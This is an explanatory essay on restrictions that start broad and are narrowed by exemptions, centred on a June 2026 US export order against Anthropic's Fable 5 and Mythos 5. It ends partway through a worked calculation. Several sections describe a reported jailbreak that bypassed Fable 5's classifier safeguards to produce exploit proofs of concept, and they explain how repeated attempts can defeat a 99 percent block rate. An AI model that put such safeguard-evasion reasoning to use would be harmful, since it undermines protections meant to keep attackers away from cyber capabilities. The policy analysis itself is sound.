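# Emergency technology restrictions that begin too broad and are narrowed by exemptions, and what they would do for AI safety

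## What restricting first and exempting later means

Governments sometimes respond to a sudden technological threat by restricting a whole category of products, uses or users, and later exempt the parts they have come to trust. They have done this with passengers' laptops, virus research, telecommunications equipment and exports. The word "crypto" covers two other, largely unrelated cases: encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can use it, and cryptocurrency, digital money that people can transfer without a bank. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied this method to advanced AI with an order on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the order on 30 June.

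In 2017, the United States imposed a restriction on electronics in aircraft cabins and lifted it airport by airport, all within four months. On 21 March the Department of Homeland Security told passengers flying to the United States from ten airports in the Middle East and North Africa to put every electronic device larger than a smartphone in checked baggage. The rule covered laptops, tablets, e-readers, cameras and travel printers. The department's *Fact Sheet* (2017) cited intelligence that terrorist groups were trying to smuggle explosives in consumer items. At the end of June the department announced stricter screening for all flights to the United States and began to exempt the airports that adopted it. Fortune (2017) reported that Emirates and Turkish Airlines had clearance by 5 July. A week later, airlines from Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Egypt were still waiting for an assessment,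 according to Fortune's *U.S. to Review Remaining Middle East Airlines Under Laptop Ban* (2017). Riyadh, the last airport, came off the list on 19 July, according to Polek's *U.S. Ends Laptop Ban with Riyadh Exemption* (2017).

### The four stages

The sequence has four stages: a trigger occurs, the government imposes a broad restriction, it grants exemptions, and it either withdraws the restriction or turns it into something permanent.

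An emergency restriction usually follows an event or a piece of intelligence that makes waiting look dangerous. The restriction is broad mainly because this trigger seldom identifies the exact products or people at fault. In 2014, for example, a run of safety lapses at US government laboratories led the White House to stop new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The National Institutes of Health's notice to applicants, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), cites those lapses as background.

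The restriction in that case covered any project that officials could "reasonably" expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Even the agency was unsure how many projects that included. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, explained at the time that the agency had first identified 18 projects that might qualify and written to the lead researchers, asking them to assess whether the pause applied to their work. The agency's director later put the number at 21, of which 10 received exceptions over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

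Officials can also choose to make a restriction broad. Under a 2025 executive order on the same kind of research, the agency's leadership asked its infectious-disease institute to list every project that might count as dangerous. The institute's staff assessed the projects and shortened the list. The leadership wanted to pause the projects before sorting them, so it objected and ordered a pause on the full list, according to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

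An exemption, broadly defined, is any release from a restriction that otherwise stays in force. Sometimes the regulator grants one after learning more about the threat. In the laptop case, airports earned exemptions by changing their screening, so the ban also put pressure on them to change. The department could still ban devices in the cabin on airlines that failed the new requirements.

Lifting a restriction can leave other requirements in its place. The laptop ban, which covered ten airports, gave way to a lighter duty that covered about 280 airports in 105 countries. The research pause ended in December 2017 and was replaced by a standing review with eight criteria, including that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the research question. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* quotes Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health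 Security, who would have liked to see the review working before the pause ended. ASPR's *Research Reviews* counts only four projects that went through the review.

### Overbreadth and underinclusion

Overbreadth is the share of restricted activity that does not contribute to the stated harm. Write R for the amount of activity that the restriction covers, H for the amount that contributes to the harm, and B for the amount that belongs to both. Then

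overbreadth = (R − B) / R

and a separate quantity, underinclusion, is the share of harmful activity that the restriction misses:

underinclusion = (H − B) / H

Suppose 1,000 firms use a new type of radio transmitter, and 50 of them run it in a way that disturbs ambulance radios. Another 30 firms cause the same disturbance with an older transmitter. If a regulator restricts the new type, 950 of the 1,000 restricted firms cause no disturbance, so overbreadth is 95 percent. The restriction also misses 30 of the 80 firms that do cause it, so underinclusion is 37.5 percent. The restriction can be both far too broad and too narrow because overbreadth is a share of the firms restricted, while underinclusion is a share of the firms causing the disturbance.

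Now the regulator exempts 605 firms, five of which turn out to be harmful. The restriction still covers 395 firms, 45 of them harmful. Overbreadth has fallen only to about 89 percent, although 600 harmless firms can operate again. Underinclusion has risen to about 44 percent. Exemptions can therefore remove most of a restriction's burden while barely changing the overbreadth figure, and each mistaken exemption allows some harm to resume.

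The measure also depends on the unit, since counting firms, hours of use or money can give different answers. The stated harm must stay fixed too, because a regulator who defines it more widely halfway through will appear to have restricted more accurately. Where the harm is rare and grave, overbreadth is close to 100 percent. The stricter screening of June 2017 applied to around 325,000 passengers a day. If the department had banned large devices for all of them, and one passenger a day had been carrying a bomb, overbreadth would have been about 99.9997 percent. Few people would reject the ban for that reason if it stopped the bomb. The important questions in such cases are how burdensome each needless restriction is and whether the restrictions stop the harm at all.

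The laptop ban was weak on that last point. In *Extending the Airplane Laptop Ban*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier observed that an attacker could fly from Doha to New York by way of Amsterdam, and that adding Amsterdam to the list would only make the attacker change planes once more. He also asked why the ban left out domestic flights. Britain's ban at the same time covered Lebanon and Tunisia, which the American list omitted, but not Qatar, Kuwait, Morocco or the United Arab Emirates, which the American list included. Unless the two countries faced different threats, at least one of the lists was wrong.

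Real cases rarely provide the numbers these formulas need. An exemption rate is at best a rough guide to overbreadth, because a regulator may exempt an activity that does carry the risk if the benefit is worth it. The pause on virus projects allowed such exemptions from the beginning. Heads of funding agencies could let a project proceed if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", whether or not it was harmless, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* sets out. The 10 exceptions among the 21 paused projects therefore don't show that the pause was 48 percent overbroad.

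### The forms of exemption and who decides them

Agencies use the words "waiver" and "exemption" in various ways, according to *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference itself uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly allowed an agency to excuse someone and "exemption" when the permission is implicit. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a Stanford Law Review article, makes a more useful distinction between "carveouts", which apply to a whole category and are written into the rule or an amendment to it, and "dispensations", which an agency grants case by case after the rule exists. Restricting first and exempting later relies on dispensations and on carveouts added after the rule is issued.

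Six forms recur in practice.

| Form | Who gets relief | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class exemption | Everyone in a described group | The legislature or agency that writes the rule | Necessary medical devices in the laptop ban |
| Named actor | One organisation or site, by name | A senior official or agency, often after talks | Riyadh airport in July 2017 |
| Individual licence | One applicant, for one transaction or activity | A licensing office, on application | A specific licence from the US sanctions office |
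| Waiver | One party, from a particular requirement | The agency, on request or by its own motion | A drone operator who shows an equally safe method |
| Temporary general licence | Anyone who meets the conditions, until a set date | The agency issues it; users check whether they qualify | A US sanctions general licence with an expiry date |
| Suspension of the whole rule | Everyone, for a period | The agency, the legislature or a court | A court order that halts a rule during a lawsuit |

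A class exemption or general licence needs no application, so it can exempt thousands of people in a day, but its drafters must be able to describe the harmless group in advance. Individual licences and waivers let officials look at each case, but they require more staff and favour applicants who can afford to apply. Schneier (2017), in *Why Extending Laptop Ban Makes No Sense*, predicted that a ban on laptops from Europe would lead airlines to set up programmes that let wealthier and more frequent fliers keep their computers. The department dropped the extension, so the prediction was never tested. The body that imposes a restriction does not always grant the exemptions. For routers, the Federal Communications Commission keeps the list of restricted equipment, while the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants the time-limited approvals.

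### How common exemptions are in US law

Coglianese and two other professors tried to measure how much of American regulation consists of relief from obligations. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center had estimated the burden of regulation by counting five terms that impose duties ("shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required"). Coglianese's team added five that lift duties ("waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance") and had a computer count both sets, with their grammatical variants, across the main bodies of federal law. To test the word lists, two coders with legal training read 150 matches in context and found that 95 percent had the expected meaning.

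| Source | Words lifting duties | Words imposing duties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register (daily record of agency actions), 2016 | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 to 5.1 |
| Code of Federal Regulations, 2017 | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 to 5.9 |
| United States Code (federal statutes), 2019 | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 to 6.5 |

The pattern also holds for regulations with a large expected effect on the economy. Of 1,210 such regulations from 1982 to 2016, 84 percent contained at least one word indicating relief. Between 1979 and 2016, agencies published an average of 567 notices a year that they labelled as waivers or exemptions, about one for every six final rules.

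Word counts measure regulatory relief only roughly. "Except" makes up half of the relief words in the Code of Federal Regulations, and much of the time it probably only marks where a rule stops, which makes relief look more common than it is. But the count may understate relief by even more, because agencies seldom have to publish the dispensations they grant, and a sentence allowing an official to waive a whole chapter counts as one word against hundreds of obligations. The study also covers all of federal law, so it doesn't show how often agencies narrow emergency measures in particular. It does establish that exemptions are a routine part of American regulation, and an emergency order without them is unusual.

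The article's more worrying finding is that exemptions generally get less legal oversight than restrictions in the US. An agency generally has to follow more procedure to impose a duty than to lift one, and people harmed by an exemption have a harder time getting into court than people harmed by a rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court sharply limited the workplace safety agency's power to tighten its standard for benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, but expressed no disapproval of the same standard's exclusion of 800,000 workers at petrol stations. A government that restricts broadly and then grants exemptions therefore moves many of its real decisions to the stage with the least legal oversight.

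### Measures that look similar

In a policy that restricts first and exempts later, officials decide most of the exemptions after the restriction has taken effect. By contrast, state shutdown orders during the COVID-19 pandemic closed many businesses and exempted "essential services" in the same text, so officials had decided what to exempt before anyone had to stop work. The difference is a matter of degree, since the laptop ban also exempted medical devices from its first day.

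A targeted ban covers only the product or actor that causes the harm, so it needs few exemptions. Many measures are targeted in one respect and broad in another. The laptop ban applied to only ten of the more than 250 airports with direct flights to the United States, but at those ten it covered nearly every device.

A general moratorium stops all work of a certain kind until some date or event, with no attempt to separate out the safe work. Flu researchers adopted one voluntarily in early 2012. The 2014 funding pause is often called a moratorium too, but it allowed exceptions, so it is closer to the pattern described here.

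Finally, staged release can widen access in almost the same way as a restriction narrowed by exemptions, starting with a few trusted users and later including the public. But a developer that stages its own release can widen or narrow access as it sees fit, and its competitors are free to do otherwise. Under a government order, the developer must wait for permission to widen access, even when it believes the danger has passed.

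Staged release is common with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced models of their day. Most people use such a model remotely, by sending a request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. These users never hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This matters for exemptions because a developer can cut off a remote customer, or let one back in, within minutes, whereas anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can keep running the model even if a later order forbids it. Developers also add safeguards, such as training, filters and monitoring, to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for one narrow task and others for a whole class of tasks, so a regulator who learns only that a jailbreak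 exists does not yet know how large the danger is.

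## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

US officials were in roughly that position on 11 June 2026, when they heard that researchers had found a jailbreak in a model Anthropic had released two days earlier. By the next evening, the Commerce Department had restricted the model and a version of it with fewer safeguards. The department exempted some users of the less guarded version after two weeks and withdrew the whole order after 18 days.

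### From the release to the order

Anthropic at first kept this family of models from the public. In April it gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break into a system) to distribute more widely. By early June about 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

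On Tuesday 9 June the company released two newer models. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work and Mythos 5 had fewer. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

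The government knew the release was coming. In the weeks before it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic search for jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No tester found one that worked across a wide range of tasks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

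Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides had also quarrelled over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut the company off soon after the government asked. Some news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any basis for the suspicion. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for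 emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Then Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model that bypassed some of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports instead that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called over the following hours.

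The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not describe. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the 90-minute deadline to the letter. In both news reconstructions of the day, the deadline was given by phone, and the letter followed when Anthropic had not complied.

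### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It was an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without a published rule. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement, which was not formally a ban, would last until further notice, and Lutnick explained how to apply, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers soon questioned whether the powers he cited covered such a broad requirement.

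The letter did not restrict Americans. They lost the models anyway, for a series of reasons that each made the next one worse:

1. Lutnick treated access to a running model as an export. A customer in Paris who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights, but Anthropic now needed a licence to serve that customer.
2. The letter also covered deemed exports. In export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. A French engineer working in Chicago therefore needed a licence as much as one in Paris, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order.
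3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many of them did not even reach the models directly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, pointed out that a company's internal tools and automated agents can pass along requests from foreign employees or contractors. To comply customer by customer, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff.
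4. The requirement applied as soon as the letter arrived, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Anthropic could not keep the service running while it built a nationality check or waited for licences, because each answer to a foreign user in the meantime might break the law.
5. Switching the models off for everyone was the one step certain to comply, and Anthropic could take it within hours.

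A "foreign person" here is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order exempted green card holders but covered Anthropic's own foreign employees without green cards. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep the models from some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that the shutdown may have served a political purpose as well as compliance, presumably because a worldwide outage puts more pressure on a government than a partial one. It is hard to see what else Anthropic could have done about Fable 5 that evening. Mythos 5 is less clear, because it had a small number of known users and Anthropic could in principle have asked each to keep its foreign staff away from the model. But large technology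 companies employ many foreign engineers, and separating them would have taken more time than the order allowed.

The restriction was too broad in two ways. First, Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, as Axios noted, so the people newly shut out by the letter itself were mostly citizens of friendly countries and foreigners living in America. Second, the restriction in practice cut off Americans too, which the government could have avoided. A few days' grace for existing customers, or a rule based on location, would have kept many of them online, though either would also have left the bypass open to more people.

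### The exemption of 26 June

By Sunday 14 June Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate, and on Monday they met officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, at the Commerce Department. The talks stalled on Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but by Thursday Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei had kept his distance and that this helped.

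On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the entities listed in the letter's Annex A, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, said the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Dey and Shepardson (2026), in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, cited a source who gave the same figure and said many were Fortune 500 companies. The government did not publish the names. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI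 model*.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. In the spring, Anthropic had drawn up the list of 111 organisations, asked the government to approve it, and later extended it on its own. Under the new arrangement, it could not add a name without Lutnick's agreement, and an organisation that relied on Mythos 5 for its security work could lose access whenever he changed his mind. For everyone else, Lutnick said, the requirements would "remain in effect until further notice" (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026).

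The exemption removed the nationality problem by giving permission to organisations. Once a bank was listed in Annex A, its Indian and German engineers could use the model like the rest of its staff, and Anthropic did not have to check anyone's nationality. If Lutnick had included such a clause on 12 June, the partners he trusted could have kept working throughout.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards and is the more dangerous of the two if misused. The government could decide who used it. Fable 5 is for the public, so a list of approved users could not make it safe, and its return depended on whether officials trusted its safeguards. Lutnick's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, which Wingrove and Metz took as a sign that the government was still wary of making the underlying technology widely available, even with Anthropic's added limits.

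The first two letters are dated 12 and 26 June, two weeks apart, and the complete reversal came on 30 June, about two and a half weeks after the first letter. Later accounts sometimes get this sequence wrong. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts one week between the two letters, and S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks.

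### Two accounts of the danger

The government never set out its case in one document. A week after the order, it had offered no official explanation, according to an article on the website of Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat. Its reasoning has to be inferred from statements by three men, who spoke at different times and stressed different things.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now co-chaired the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest account in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of Fable's guardrails. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused", as the Miami Herald quoted him. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein, and accused Anthropic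 of putting its consumer product before safety. He also said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, Tom's Hardware reported.

According to Dawn, Lutnick cited another danger in his letter of 12 June, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain what had made this risk urgent that Friday. The danger he cited fits poorly with Sacks's account, since a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a Chinese spy.

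Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The State, Defense and Energy departments did not formally review the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

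On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June it had studied Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and it gave more detail. Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

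Fable 5 had blocked such ordinary work partly because of a design choice. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak only gets a user into the margin, while a more serious one gives access to harmful abilities. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. If that is right, Sacks was correct that someone had got past the guardrails but wrong about what they could access as a result.

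Some of the administration's supporters claimed far more than this. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* includes their claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns described a smaller problem. Amazon was worried that the bypass let Fable 5 write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use these to understand and repair vulnerabilities, but an attacker could also start from one.

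One outside expert who read the Amazon report, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than its contents justified. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Moussouris's judgement counts for more because she had seen the evidence, although Anthropic had shown it to her.

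The tests on weaker models are the most useful evidence available, because they measure what the bypass added. If an attacker can get the same code from a model already on the market, removing Fable 5 barely slows that attacker down. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The tests also cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. They show that weaker models could produce what Amazon's researchers obtained, but not whether someone more skilled could have used the same technique to obtain something worse. The government has published no test showing that anyone did.

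Only Anthropic has reported CAISI's view of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. That would be awkward for Kessler, who had named CAISI as the place where the department assesses such risks. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw. Still, on the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this bypass. The tests do not show whether foreign intelligence services could have misused the models in some other way.

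The sides disagree less than they seem to about whether Anthropic refused. The company kept Fable 5 online after officials asked it to act, and argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said a pause would have avoided the affair. That may well be true, but if Anthropic's source is right about the 1 pm call, the company had an hour and a half to act and no details of the threat. Training a new safeguard takes longer than that, so the offer to "fix" the problem was in practice a demand to remove the models.

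### What changed before the order ended

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close contact with the government. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests are passed to Opus 4.8. The figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists unreported jailbreaks.

Even for the known technique, 99 percent is less final than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. Suppose that one attempt in 100 gets through and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who makes 100 attempts then has a chance of

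1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent, of succeeding at least once. Since the true failure rate is below one in 100, the true chance is lower. Anthropic also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring gives it a chance to notice a user who keeps trying.

The classifier stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Miller quotes the company's warning that some of these tasks would temporarily fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks. Users had complained that the safeguards were too broad even before the order, and the settlement replaced an overbroad legal restriction with a technical one slightly broader than those earlier safeguards.

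None of the announced changes concerns nationality. The classifier applies to Americans and foreigners alike, and Anthropic announced no way to tell them apart. Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, noted that it was still unclear what the company had done about access by foreign nationals, the subject of the order. Most likely, officials wanted the models offline until Anthropic had dealt with the bypass, and they restricted foreign access because that was what export law allowed them to restrict.

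Lutnick withdrew the controls on Tuesday 30 June, in a third letter, also addressed to Brown. He referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" and wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the letter recorded three commitments by the company:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
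- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer list of its own commitments. It will give designated government partners early access to any new model that materially advances abilities that matter for national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will also assign technical staff to work alongside the government's testers, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for joint research. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the order, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, including on Fable 5, and the commitments largely expand that practice.

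The effect of the three letters on each group of users was as follows.

| Users | 9 to 12 June | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | Open | Shut | Shut | Open |
| US organisations in Annex A (Mythos 5) | Open to those Anthropic had admitted | Shut | Reopening | Open |
| Other partners, including foreign ones (Mythos 5) | Open to those Anthropic had admitted | Shut | Shut | Still under discussion with the government |
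| Anthropic's foreign employees | Open | Shut | Mythos 5 only | Open |

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the company had returned to its position before the order, which is nearly right for Fable 5 but less so for Mythos 5. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about the remaining domestic and international partners for Mythos 5. The third letter may help explain Anthropic's caution. In it, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", and Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for deciding when either had happened, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

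## Deciding whether to restrict before the facts are known

In the first hours after a report like Amazon's, an official can leave the product alone, restrict only the part that looks dangerous, or restrict the whole category and exempt the safe parts later. Leaving Fable 5 alone would have meant trusting Anthropic to repair it while people kept using it. A narrow order might have required Anthropic to block the reported bypass, or to refuse all cybersecurity requests until it had a fix. Lutnick chose the broad restriction when nobody outside a few companies knew how serious the bypass was.

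### The case for going broad

The best argument for a broad restriction is that some harm cannot be undone. An official can lift a needless ban, but if an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network and copy patients' records, no later order can get the records back. A narrow restriction also requires the official to guess where the danger is, and people can evade it. Passengers could have evaded the laptop ban by changing planes, and someone whose jailbreak stops working can reword the prompt. A broad restriction can work even if the official has misunderstood the attack.

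The economists Arrow and Fisher formalized this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than one who expects to learn nothing. Claude Henry described the same effect that year.

Suppose a dam is worth 60 if a planner builds it today and 55 if she builds it in a year. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and in a year she will know which. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam now and gets 60. If she waits, she keeps the valley if it is worth 100 and otherwise builds the dam, now worth 55, so she gets 77.5 on average. If she waited but learned nothing, she would get only 55. The difference between waiting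 with and without the information, 22.5, is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

On this view, leaving a dangerous model online is like flooding the valley, and a ban is like waiting a year. The comparison holds only if someone learns something during the ban. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning by Adner and Levinthal that not every decision made in stages is an option. An option also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what the holder can lose, and a real decision at the end. A ban "until further notice", with no planned test or decision date, does poorly on all three.

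A ban can also prevent some learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separate learning by waiting from learning by doing, or finding out about a technology by using more of it. In their model, a firm expands a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it cannot reverse the expansion. The firm either gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. The regulator does not know what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, and limiting expansion now preserves the option of stopping later.

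This analysis supports restraint under uncertainty, but it favours a moving limit over a complete stop. While an AI model is offline, its users can't discover new jailbreaks, although the developer and government testers can keep looking. The analysis also does not establish where the limit should be, which is what an official most needs to know in the first hours.

### The objection that precaution is risky too

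The precautionary principle is a related argument in law and politics. It began in environmental protection and spread to public health and dangerous technologies, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which defends applying it to AI under international law. Its best-known critic is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts the weak version, that regulators need not wait for certainty before acting. He attacks the strong version, under which a possible risk requires regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

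Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation creates risks too. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. A proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water, for example, would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. Sunstein doesn't commit to any estimate of how spending affects health, but he notes that on the most pessimistic one, an expense of that size could itself cause as many as 30 deaths.

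He also explains that people overlook the side effects of avoiding a danger because those effects are out of view, while a vivid danger gets attention regardless of its probability. He thinks some people probably put themselves at greater risk during the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington by driving further to stay safe. An official who has just heard about one alarming jailbreak is in a similar position. In June, the order that kept attackers from using Mythos 5 also took it away from the security teams who were using it to find and repair flaws.

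Sunstein's objection defeats the strong principle as a decision rule, but it leaves the option argument mostly intact, because a proper calculation of option value already counts what is lost by waiting. He later came close to saying this himself in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The remaining dispute is over how much is lost by keeping that option open.

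Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think that restricting AI before the facts are known often does more harm than good. They argue that restrictions in democracies may not lower the long-run risk of catastrophe if authoritarian states continue their research, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. These arguments are stronger against years of regulation than against an order lasting days. Their own proposal fits emergencies better. They want governments to collect information about advanced models and build expertise beforehand, because a well-informed government can respond to an emergency with lighter measures. They published the paper in April 2026, two months before the order on Fable 5.

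### A worked comparison

A small calculation with invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p, and that without restriction it causes 100 units of harm a day if it is dangerous and none if it isn't.

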